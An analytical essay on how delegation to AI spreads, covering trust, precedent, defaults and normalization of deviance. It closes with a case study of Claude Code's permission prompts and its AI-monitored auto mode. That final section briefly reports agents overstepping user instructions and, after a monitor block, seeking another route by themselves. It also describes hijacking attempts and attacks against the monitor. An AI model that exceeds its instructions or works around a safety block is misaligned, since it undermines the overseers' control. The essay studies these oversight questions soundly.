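Selection of this kind matters more if people differ greatly in how much they like to delegate. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) found large differences among undergraduates who did 16 small tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user's account. Of the 73 students, 23 had no AI assistant, 25 could use one if they wished, and 25 were told to rely on one as much as possible.

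Among the 50 students with an assistant, differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how often they used it. Instructing students to rely on it raised average use only modestly, and some students in that group hardly used it. The kind of job made no clear difference. Students used the assistant about as often to delete records as to read them, although deletion is riskier.

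Dizon and colleagues hypothesize that people may have a fairly stable tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure trust. If they are right, a single delegation probably does little to change that tendency. The rise in auto-approval would then be due more to who keeps using the agent than to changes in individual users.

But researchers cannot tell from one session whether a student's behavior reflects a stable personality or a habit formed at the start. One student might try the assistant on the first job by chance and keep using it because it is already open, while another might start by clicking through the menus and continue that way. By the sixteenth job, they would look like two different kinds of person. To separate these explanations, researchers have to decide who uses AI first. Yu and colleagues did this, and the first use did matter in their experiment.

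Their data also show signs of personal tendencies. In the first study, 17.5% of participants used the chatbot for every task and 20.7% never used it, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI used it more. The two findings are compatible, because an early delegation could make everyone somewhat more likely to delegate again while the people keenest to delegate remained so. An office full of reluctant officers would then still come to delegate more, but from a lower starting point.

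### Whether trust moves from one task to the next

In the benefits office, A and B are different tasks. Success with letters will encourage the office to automate sorting only if people carry their trust in the software from one task to the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

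Each participant did ten rounds of every task, with the three tasks in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right the next time.

When a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. People who thought the assistant more accurate were also more likely to delegate to it. If the same ratio held for an officer who, after a year of using software for letters, thinks it is right 90% of the time rather than 60%, the officer would start with about 9 points more confidence in its ability to sort claims. That might be enough to tip a close decision toward delegating that task too, even if the software does it badly.

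Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. Someone who has never seen the software sort a claim can reasonably treat the letters it writes as weak evidence of its overall quality. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how often software that writes good letters also sorts claims well.

The carry-over can also prevent a slide if the letters are bad, and it may fade quickly. If the same proportion carried over again, less than 1 of the original 10 points would remain by the third task.

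The experiment also measured how quickly people learn within a task. Biswas and colleagues compared their estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. In this case, the estimate should change by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t).

Here f is 1 if the assistant's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the estimate that Bayes' rule gives before that answer, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest. How firmly the person held the original opinion is measured by n₀, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier answers. If someone starts at 60% with an n₀ of 10, their estimate should rise by about 3.6 points after one right answer or fall by about 5.5 points after a wrong one. The participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

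Slow learning delays the growth of trust as well as its loss, so it does not make a ratchet by itself. Going back becomes harder than going forward if people check less once they trust the software. For example, an officer thinks the software is right 90% of the time, again with an n₀ of 10. A software update then reduces its true accuracy to 60%. By Bayes' rule, about 10 checked claims should bring her estimate down to 75%. If she adjusts only half as far each time, she needs about 30.

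When the software was new, the officer checked every claim, so she would have seen 30 results after 30 claims. Now she checks one in 50, so seeing 30 results takes 1,500 claims. Participants in the experiment saw the right answer after every round, but an officer may discover a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals. The office could get her results sooner by having her check every claim for a week, if she can still assess a claim herself.

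## Precedent and equal treatment: when one permission becomes a reason for the next

A manager who believes software should not decide claims may still have to let it decide more of them, because an earlier permission gives other people an argument for the next one. Suppose her office already lets software decide applications for heating grants. The team that handles housing benefit asks for the same system and wants to know what makes its claims different. If she has no answer that would satisfy the team, or a court, she may have to agree, even though her opinion of the software has not changed.

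With precedent, people offer an earlier decision as a reason for a later one, and that reason can bind or persuade someone whose views have not changed. Precedent can also change people's views. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* observes that judges are somewhat reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgement, so they may defer to the thinking behind earlier decisions that do not strictly bind them. The difference would become clear if a higher court annulled the decision on heating grants. A manager who had come to believe in the software would still want it for housing benefit, while one who was only following precedent would go back to refusing it.

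### The reason behind the permission

A court usually justifies decision A on some ground that may also cover decision B. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* gives the example of a ban on racial, sexual and religious slurs. If the US Supreme Court upheld the ban because slurs are "low-value speech", lower courts might feel bound to uphold bans on profanity or flag burning, which some people also consider low in value. Volokh calls this a legal effect slippery slope because courts reach B through their ordinary duty to apply precedent.

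The same could happen with permissions for AI. A medical board might let software renew prescriptions for patients stable on a blood-pressure drug. If the board's stated reason is that the software makes no more mistakes than doctors, a supplier with equally good figures for changing doses would have a strong claim to permission for that too. A vaguer reason, such as that the benefits outweigh the risks, would not commit the board to allowing dose changes, but it would also give opponents no standard to hold the board to. The board may also have claimed a new power, such as deciding which parts of medicine need a doctor, and it would keep that power for later applications even if the first use was modest.

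Volokh does not think this gives people much reason to oppose A, because A's supporters can ask for a narrower justification. The board could say that it allows renewals only because a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. That reason would not cover a first prescription and probably would not cover a new dose. If a permission is carefully worded, then, a slide past it happens only if later decision-makers extend it without being obliged to.

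### Unequal treatment as the worst option

One reason to extend A is that A without B seems unfair. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Equality Slippery Slopes* imagines a vote on school vouchers, which parents could use at private secular schools (A) or at any private school, including religious ones (B). The voters divide in the same proportions as in the earlier vote on marijuana, so B again fails if proposed outright but passes in two steps. The second step succeeds because a minority of voters oppose vouchers but think that leaving out religious schools is worse than having vouchers for all. B can therefore pass even though most voters never accept that the two kinds of school must be treated alike.

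Volokh gives a similar example about a court with nine judges, and it also fits the medical board. Doctors are scarce in the countryside, so the board is considering software that would renew prescriptions in rural clinics only (A). The board could also allow the software everywhere (B) or keep doctors in charge of all renewals (0). Two of the nine members prefer 0 but consider A the worst outcome, because it would set one standard of care for the city and another for the country.

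| Order of preference | Members | 0 to B | 0 to A | A to B | B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, B, A | 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| A, 0, B | 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| B, A, 0 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In favour | | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The board would reject software everywhere by five votes to four in a single vote, but it ends up approving it in two steps. The three members in the second row wanted to help rural patients, but they brought about the outcome they like least.

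The last column shows that five members would then prefer to return to doctors. If members voted on preferences alone, the board could end up back where it started. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a court in this position would stay at B if even one judge who preferred 0 felt bound by precedent. So respect for precedent can keep the shift in place after a majority has come to regret it.

Precedent would slow both delegation to AI and its reversal if it also protected the original arrangement, in which people do the work. A law that reserves prescribing to licensed professionals gives doctors some protection of this kind. Much office work has none, because before software could sort claims, nobody needed a rule requiring a person to do it. The first ruling on the question may therefore be one that allows software to do the work. Anyone who wants to reverse that ruling has to argue against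 a precedent, which its supporters never had to do.

Volokh expects equality slopes to be more common among judges than among voters or legislators, because judges have to justify their distinctions and may refuse a compromise that seems illogical to them. A medical board that publishes its reasons is in a similar position, but the director of a private company can usually let the marketing department use an AI system and forbid it in payroll without explaining the difference to anyone.

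The strength of a claim to equal treatment also depends on what is being compared. A rival supplier whose software does the same task just as well has a very strong claim to the same permission, but granting it adds another product without delegating another kind of decision. Giving city patients the same quick renewals as rural patients can extend the delegation to many more people. The hardest case to make is that software should diagnose illness because it already renews prescriptions, since the two tasks are obviously different.

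Concern for equality can also lead back to 0. A court that finds it discriminatory to limit vouchers to secular schools might strike down the whole scheme and leave the legislature to start again. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that parents who already used the vouchers would then press for a scheme that included religious schools, not for an end to vouchers. Rural patients who had grown used to quick renewals would probably also press for a broader scheme instead of none.

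Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients end their lives. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the courts then extended the same treatment to cases where patients had unbearable suffering but were not dying, then to a case where the suffering was mental, and later to the case of a fifty-year-old woman in mental pain partly caused by the death of her two sons. Her doctor argued that "intolerable psychological suffering is no different from intolerable physical suffering", and the court agreed.

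This is better evidence than the order of events alone, because the stated reasoning included the comparison with earlier cases. But it doesn't show what the courts would have done without those cases. Judges who already sympathised with the woman's doctor could have cited the precedents for support, and could have reached the same result on other grounds without them.

### When a line costs too much to police

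People may also abandon A because it is too much trouble to apply. Volokh reports that the Supreme Court once came within one vote of ending the rule that obscene material has no constitutional protection, partly because judges found it so hard to say what was obscene. Sometimes the trouble is that applying A is embarrassing. The Court at first protected religious practices that were central to the beliefs of established groups. It later protected more idiosyncratic beliefs too, partly because the Justices decided that a secular court should not judge which beliefs are central to someone's religion.

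A benefits office faces both problems if its rule lets software decide only simple claims. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 6,000 are simple. An officer needs 20 minutes to decide a claim and 5 minutes to tell whether it is simple.

| Arrangement | Hours spent sorting | Hours spent deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide every claim | 0 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Software decides simple claims | 833 | 1,333 | 2,167 |
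| Software decides every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle arrangement, officers spend 833 hours, more than a third of their remaining time, finding out which claims they are supposed to decide. A director looking for savings will notice those hours. She could remove them by having the software sort the claims too, but then a sorting mistake could keep a difficult claim from ever reaching an officer. The rules would still reserve difficult claims for officers, but no person would check which claims those were.

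A rule that officers must give each recommendation a "meaningful" review would be awkward to enforce, because an inspector would have to tell experienced officers that the thought they gave to a claim was not meaningful. Inspectors might settle for counting minutes or signatures, which are easier to check but which an officer can supply without thinking about the claim.

The office could avoid the cost of sorting claims either by automating all of them or by giving them all back to officers, so that cost alone doesn't determine which it will choose. Giving them all back would require 3,333 hours instead of 2,167, while more automation would save money, so the office is more likely to automate. But if courts fined it heavily for each difficult claim that the software wrongly decided, it might be cheaper to stop using the software.

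### A theory that covers more than its first case

Rizzo and Whitman describe slippery slopes in law and policy as chains of arguments. People argue about a decision by applying a rule, about a rule by applying a theory of what the rule is for, and about a theory by appealing to a broader outlook, which they call a research programme. In their example, a professor refuses a student a second chance at an exam because the rule requires a doctor's note. The student replies that his great-aunt has died and that the rule exists to allow for good reasons, which shifts the argument from the decision to the rule. If the professor accepts his theory, other students with good reasons and no doctor's note can use it too.

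The theory an office adopts to justify its first delegation also affects which later ones it can justify. Suppose an office lets software decide heating grants, which depend only on age and income. Its theory could be that software may decide where the law leaves no room for discretion, or that software may decide wherever it is as accurate as an officer. Both theories support the grants equally well. The first doesn't cover housing benefit, because officers can make exceptions for hardship, but the second will as soon as a better model matches the officers' accuracy.

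This makes it harder to separate a slippery slope from a common cause such as better models. If the office has accepted accuracy as its test, each improvement in the models lets more tasks pass it. The earlier decision and the better model then both contribute to the next delegation. An office that had adopted the narrower theory might not delegate housing benefit, even with the same model.

A first decision can also change the facts so that a previously irrelevant argument applies. Rizzo and Whitman consider publicly funded healthcare, which gives taxpayers a financial interest in other people's risky habits and so a reason to regulate them. They cite California's motorcycle helmet law, in force since 1992, which legislators passed partly because taxpayers bore most of the cost of accidents. Similarly, once an office has automated half its decisions, people might complain that the software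 and the officers reach different results for claimants in the same circumstances, which nobody could have said when officers decided every case.

Vague words let a chain of this kind run further. Rizzo and Whitman call one such process "sorites with precedent", after the puzzle of the heap of sand. Decision-makers place every case on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking an action, and treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. They approve a case at 0.95, then one at 0.9 because it resembles the last, then one at 0.85. After seventeen such steps they approve a case at 0.1, which is close to the clearest case for refusal on their own scale.

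The error is to assume that if the first case resembles the second, and the second resembles the third, then the first must resemble the third. An office that lets software decide "routine" claims could make this mistake if it judges whether each new kind of claim is routine by comparing it only with the last kind it allowed.

The order of the cases matters too. If the office had started by refusing a case at 0.05, the same reasoning could have led it to refuse each higher case in turn, until it turned down claims that software could obviously handle. Rizzo and Whitman add that if cases arrive from both ends, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. An office that wanted to avoid a slide could therefore require the supplier to show that each new kind of claim is suitable, rather than requiring objectors to show that it differs from the last.

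### Comparing each device with an earlier one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices, including most that use AI, if the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on sale. That earlier device may have been cleared the same way, so the comparisons can form a long chain.

A clearance here helps cause later ones almost by definition, because a manufacturer that has no suitable earlier device to name must take another route, which is usually slower and more demanding. The new device may use a different technology from the earlier one if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that it performs as well. A program that finds fractures by machine learning can therefore, in principle, be cleared on the basis of an older program that works without machine learning.

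If reviewers tolerated a small loss at each comparison, the losses could add up. If the first tool found 95% of fractures and each of ten successors was one percentage point worse than the one before, the last would find only 85%. The legal standard does not permit such a deliberate decline, but a test on a few hundred scans may not detect a one-point difference. Comparing every new tool with the first one as well as the latest would reveal the drift. Successors may also be better than the tools they follow, in which case detection would improve over time.

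However, each new device in a chain does not necessarily delegate more to AI. Ten fracture programs might all mark suspicious scans for a radiologist, who still makes the diagnosis. A manufacturer who wanted to remove the radiologist would be changing what the device is for, and the FDA requires the new device to have the same intended use as the earlier one. The procedure therefore makes it easy to add another tool that does the same job, and harder to use the existing tools as a reason for handing over the diagnosis. How much protection this gives depends on how precisely reviewers describe the intended use. "Helps to find fractures" could also cover a tool that replaces the radiologist, while "marks scans for a radiologist to read" does not.

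### Whether the line can wait

The usual reply to slippery slope arguments is that people can refuse the next step when it comes up. This is also a reply to arguments from precedent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes the law professor Rick Hills, who says there is a "conceptual ledge" beside every slippery slope. He thinks a sufficiently careful theory will always provide somewhere to stop.

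Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, answers that the people who later decide on B may not respect the line, just as the benefits manager's successor might not. Frederick Schauer's 1985 article on slippery slopes, which Rizzo and Whitman quote, defines a slippery-slope argument as one in which the speaker concedes that the present case looks harmless and can be distinguished in words from the dangerous one, but argues that allowing it will still make the dangerous one more likely. Pointing out that a line exists therefore does not refute the argument.

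Scholars differ on why people would cross a line they could have respected. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Schauer identified imprecise language and the limited comprehension of later decision-makers as causes. Lode, in a 1999 article quoted in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, suggests that people tend to treat closely related cases as the same even when they are logically distinct. These explanations involve something like a mistake, but Volokh adds that later judges may fully understand the original boundary and cross it because they prefer B to A.

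Clearer drafting would help a successor who might misread the rule on simple claims, but it would do little to restrain one who thinks the rule is silly.

American constitutional history offers some support for Volokh's reply. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives, relying on the rights of married couples. Three Justices wrote separately that the ruling "in no way interferes" with state regulation of sexual misconduct, and they quoted an earlier opinion that listed homosexuality among the things a state may forbid. Volokh traces how the Court then relied on *Griswold* in 1972 to protect unmarried couples, in 1973 to recognise a right to abortion, and in 2003 to strike down laws against homosexual conduct. Legislation had similar effects. In 1989 a newspaper editorial assured readers that a Massachusetts anti-discrimination law would not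 put the state on a slope toward gay marriage. But when the state's highest court required recognition of same-sex marriages in 2003, it cited the legislature's ban on discrimination as part of its reasoning.

Many people welcome these results, and Volokh supports same-sex marriage. They matter for precedent because written assurances did not bind later judges. But Volokh concedes that changing attitudes to sexuality could have produced both the early and the later decisions. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, makes the same objection about an imagined slide from compulsory health insurance to compulsory broccoli, since similar motives would lie behind both laws. A government determined to automate its offices might likewise approve two systems in a row and cite the first only because it was convenient.

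Courts have also sometimes declined to extend a precedent. The Supreme Court refused in 1986 to extend the right of privacy to homosexual conduct, then overruled that decision seventeen years later, which shows that judges can undo a precedent they have come to reject, including one that blocked a further extension. In 1872 the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that otherwise it might have to accept incest and polygamy. Volokh notes that American law has since distinguished interracial marriage from polygamy. Courts have also rejected arguments that existing exceptions to free speech justify new ones for hateful opinions.

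The objection does not answer slippery slope arguments in general, but it is a good answer to anyone who treats a precedent as a guarantee of the next step. Judges distinguish earlier cases, limit them to their facts and sometimes overrule them, and regulators can do much the same with their own permissions. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* argues that if we are bad at respecting distinctions, we will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so accepting a few good ones may lead us to accept many bad ones. A medical board would make that mistake if it refused every modest use of software for fear of the next.

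Permission to use AI for one task is most likely to become a precedent for the next when the board's stated reason also fits the next task, or when only a word like "routine" separates the two. This is less likely when the difference is easy to check and someone has both the standing and a motive to insist on it, as doctors would if software began to write first prescriptions.

### Which acts set a precedent

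Most acts of delegation to AI set no precedent of this kind. An officer can ask a chatbot to improve one paragraph of a letter without announcing a reason or creating a rule, and her colleagues may never know. If another officer later asks to use a chatbot for medical assessments, he cannot argue that the office owes him the same treatment.

That changes as the act becomes more public. If her manager sees the letter and tells the team that chatbots are fine for drafting, colleagues can ask why they are not fine for summarising a claimant's file. If head office puts the permission into its handbook, other offices and suppliers can cite it. The permission will also remain in the handbook after the manager has left and everyone has forgotten that the original question was about one paragraph.

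An exception can have the same effect even when no one means it as a rule. A director who lets one overworked office send out automatic decisions for a month may think of it as an emergency measure. If she does not say so in writing, the next overworked office will ask for the same permission.

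## Changed defaults and small steps

An office can also delegate more because a supplier changes a setting, without anyone asking for permission. Suppose officers have to press a button to see what the software recommends for a claim. After an update, every file opens with the recommendation already in the decision box, and an officer who disagrees has to delete it. She can still decide the claim herself, but she may do so less often.

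A default is the setting or procedure that applies when nobody makes a choice. The default effect is the difference between the share of people who take an option when it is the default and the share who take it when they have to ask for it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which employees were 50% more likely to take part in a company pension if the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

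Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people stick with defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read the default as advice from whoever set it, so it has less effect on those who distrust that person. Finally, people treat the default as something they already have, so loss aversion makes giving it up weigh more than gaining the alternative.

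Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how far each of these applied in past studies. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or like the status quo, but ease made no clear difference. However, the ratings were rough, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this, as when Chile, which had let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, later required a notarised statement.

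### How far a default moves people

Across 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that making an option the default raised its share by about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. Their overall estimate was *d* = 0.68, where *d* measures an effect in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, an arcsine formula converts the two shares into *d*:

*d* = 2 arcsin √*q*₁ − 2 arcsin √*q*₀.

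Here *q*₁ is the share who take the option when it is the default, and *q*₀ is the share who take it when they have to ask.

That estimate may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates the average. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this in a large collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data favoured a positive effect by about three to one.

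Suppose that 40 of 100 officers would use the software's recommendations if they had to ask for them. The table shows how many would use them if they were the default, under each estimate of the default effect. One estimate is from *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which pooled 14 default effects.

| Source of the estimate | *d* (95% interval) | Officers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
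| Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) | 73 (66 to 79) |
| *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, defaults | 0.58 (0.17 to 1.00) | 68 (48 to 86) |
| Maier and colleagues, wider class, corrected | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 46 (40 to 61) |
| Maier and colleagues, wider class, corrected, most precise results | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) | 51 (40 to 64) |

The new default might therefore change the choices of 33 officers or only six. The corrected figures cover other nudges besides defaults, so they may understate the effect of defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked for missing studies. Their method suggested that those studies would have shown larger effects, but they advise caution because the results varied so widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were unclear and two were in the opposite direction.

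Whether nudges work in general is still disputed. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, most of them of poor quality, that found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correcting for publication bias. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that an average near zero does not mean nudges never work. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero would require many unpublished negative effects. The same data could come from a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot.

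An average is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting, and it matters more what makes a default strong. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021), defaults had a larger effect on people who had to decide quickly, and little or none on people who had longer. An officer with 60 claims to finish before lunch has to decide quickly. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that nudges work better on people who already wanted the option, and that they work equally well on quick and deliberate decisions. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the experiments on time.

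### Changes too small to fight over

People can also let a large change through because it arrives in small pieces. Volokh asks how you would react to a ban on .50-caliber rifles if you had never met anyone who owned one. He thinks most people would say they didn't care, because they have limited time for politics and would rather spend it on big proposals. Journalists also prefer novelty, so it is hard to interest an editor in the sixth or seventh step in a series.

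The benefits office might let its software decide the smallest claims, and each update from the supplier might raise the limit a little. Suppose each update gives the software another 2% of claims, and an officer would need three hours to work out what the update changes. She would spend that long on a change affecting 10% of claims, but not on one affecting 2%. After 25 updates, the software decides half the claims and she has examined none of the changes.

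When a change seems minor, people also tend to defer to those who are supposed to know about it. The officer may assume the IT department checked the update, while the IT department assumes the supplier did.

Objecting can be embarrassing too. Volokh observes that people who like to seem moderate avoid fighting over small matters, while supporters of a change may not mind seeming insistent. An officer who protests when the limit rises from £50 to £60 a week looks petty, especially if she accepted the rise from £40 to £50. The supplier's next request may be smaller still, such as closing a "loophole" that sends some £55 claims to officers by mistake.

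This differs from a shift in attitudes because the officer's opinion of automation need not change. If someone had asked her at the start whether software should decide half the claims, she would have said no, and she would still say no today, but nobody asks her.

Volokh illustrates the strategy with a television interview about a ban on assault weapons, given by Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California. She said opponents feared that a series of very small steps would go further than most Americans wanted before they noticed, and she agreed that it had to happen one step at a time. The interview is evidence that a politician believed in small steps, but it doesn't establish that they work, and Volokh leaves open whether she was right.

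Indifference to small changes could also make it easier to reverse them, because few people would fight a proposal to lower the limit by £10. Volokh says small steps succeed when respected institutions or highly committed people support them. In the benefits office, the supplier and the manager with a savings target both have a reason to propose the next rise, but it is less clear who would propose a cut.

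### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes people do notice each small step, and when nothing goes wrong, they take that as proof that the step was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her explanation of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and that a rule that began as a firm limit came to seem like a suggestion.

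The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes its central argument that companies let unreliable output from AI models trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they relax or drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

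A short run of good results is weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent causes serious damage in one session out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 sessions will pass without any. A team that removes a safeguard after 100 sessions without serious damage would probably have seen the same record if the agent were ten times safer.

Rehberger's essay is an argument about a pattern he sees among suppliers and their customers, and does not measure how common it is. Relaxing a rule after a good record can also be sensible if the record is long enough and someone has checked for unnoticed failures.

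Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, uses the same concept to argue against asking people to approve each action an AI agent takes. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares approvers to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms. He expects approvers to do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. Amazon would rather limit what each agent can do and hold the person who deployed it responsible.

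Rehberger and Brandwine could both be right. If approvers have stopped reading what they approve, removing them makes the company only slightly less safe at first. But the company has then made the lapse its official procedure, and unless it adds another safeguard, it permanently loses the protection the approvers were supposed to provide.

### Claude Code's permission prompts

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Code, which by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that many stopped paying close attention. Some turned the prompts off. Anthropic now offers an alternative called auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

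Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the check missed about nine of them, or 17%. The company called this a substantial improvement for people who used no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic intended auto mode for people who were already skipping the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble.

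Five months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The change therefore applied to people who had never asked to skip the prompts, including any who read them carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision largely by how users responded to permission prompts. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command.

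Many users had also loosened the permission prompts in small steps. By June, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. Someone who adds a rule to stop one annoying prompt may not realise how much else it allows.

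An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people were careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. Users do push back on some questions, as the rejected plans show, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design rather than because she sees a danger.

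Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check stopped 89% of them. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

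| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring the tester's approval in addition to the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the testers who clicked through fastest also saw the most prompts, part of that drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue within a session also cannot explain most of their failures, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have already formed a habit of approving in other work, or had trouble recognising the danger.

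Users had approved so many prompts that Anthropic could treat approval as a formality, and this habit became the argument for removing the approval step. Vaughan described a similar process at NASA, where a departure from the rule gradually became the rule. Unlike NASA, Anthropic replaced the safeguard that people had stopped using with another one.

### Whether users are safer

Anthropic argues that auto mode makes users safer, and for many of them it is probably right. Someone who used to bypass every check now has one. Auto mode also ignores the broadest standing approval rules, so it examines commands that users had been letting through unseen.

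Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes work by hand. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions contained more work in which a mistake could do serious damage.

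Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, though it did bring in outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, and Anthropic's improvements cut the check's miss rate from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with malicious instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so this result is weak evidence of how much the check adds.

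The main difficulty is that Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode is clearly as safe by that standard. In March the company had also considered a user who reviews carefully, but the August results don't show that such a user is better off with auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

It also compared the check with a form of human review that makes people inattentive. Suppose 1,000 commands include one dangerous one. On Anthropic's figures, the check would flag about four of the safe commands and probably the dangerous one. A person who had to judge only those five or so might read them properly, instead of approving 1,000 prompts. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from the March tests and the detection rate from August. Auto mode only partly works this way. After a block,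 Claude sometimes asks the user but usually looks for another route by itself, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. It noted that the figures in its August article were specific to Claude Code. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the experiment with 1,053 testers covered only coding. People who use an agent for other work may read prompts more or less carefully, and the check may be better or worse at recognising dangerous actions in that work.

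### A keystroke to go back

Users' habitual approval of commands probably contributed to the introduction of auto mode. If users had caught most of the dangerous commands, Anthropic would have lost its main argument for it. But Anthropic also wanted its newer models to work for hours without interruption, and OpenAI's rival product, Codex, has an automatic review mode too. Better models and competition might have led to a similar change even if users had been more careful.

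The new default may in turn cause further delegation. Comparing the plans that changed on 14 August with business accounts where auto mode remained optional for longer could test this. A rise in the use of auto mode alone would not show that the default caused it, because use was already spreading as people gained experience with the agent.

Whether the shift lasts depends partly on who controls the setting. Anthropic could make manual approval the default again, and the same inertia would then keep many people there, so default effects alone are not a ratchet. An administrator can also change the default for a whole organisation at once, in either direction. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for 550 employees.

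A user can easily leave auto mode by pressing Shift and Tab, and an administrator can disable it for everyone. But perhaps few people will, because auto mode rarely reminds them that they can, unless it blocks something they wanted or lets through something that causes damage. Manual approval is more annoying. It interrupts a developer dozens of times a day, and each interruption reminds her that she could turn it off.

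The keystroke also restores only the prompts. If she approves them as automatically as the testers did, she gets the interruptions back but little of the protection. To regain the protection, she would have to go back to reading each command, which takes time and attention, and by then she may have lost the skill to judge them. Developers who first used Claude Code after August may never have formed the habit of reviewing its commands.

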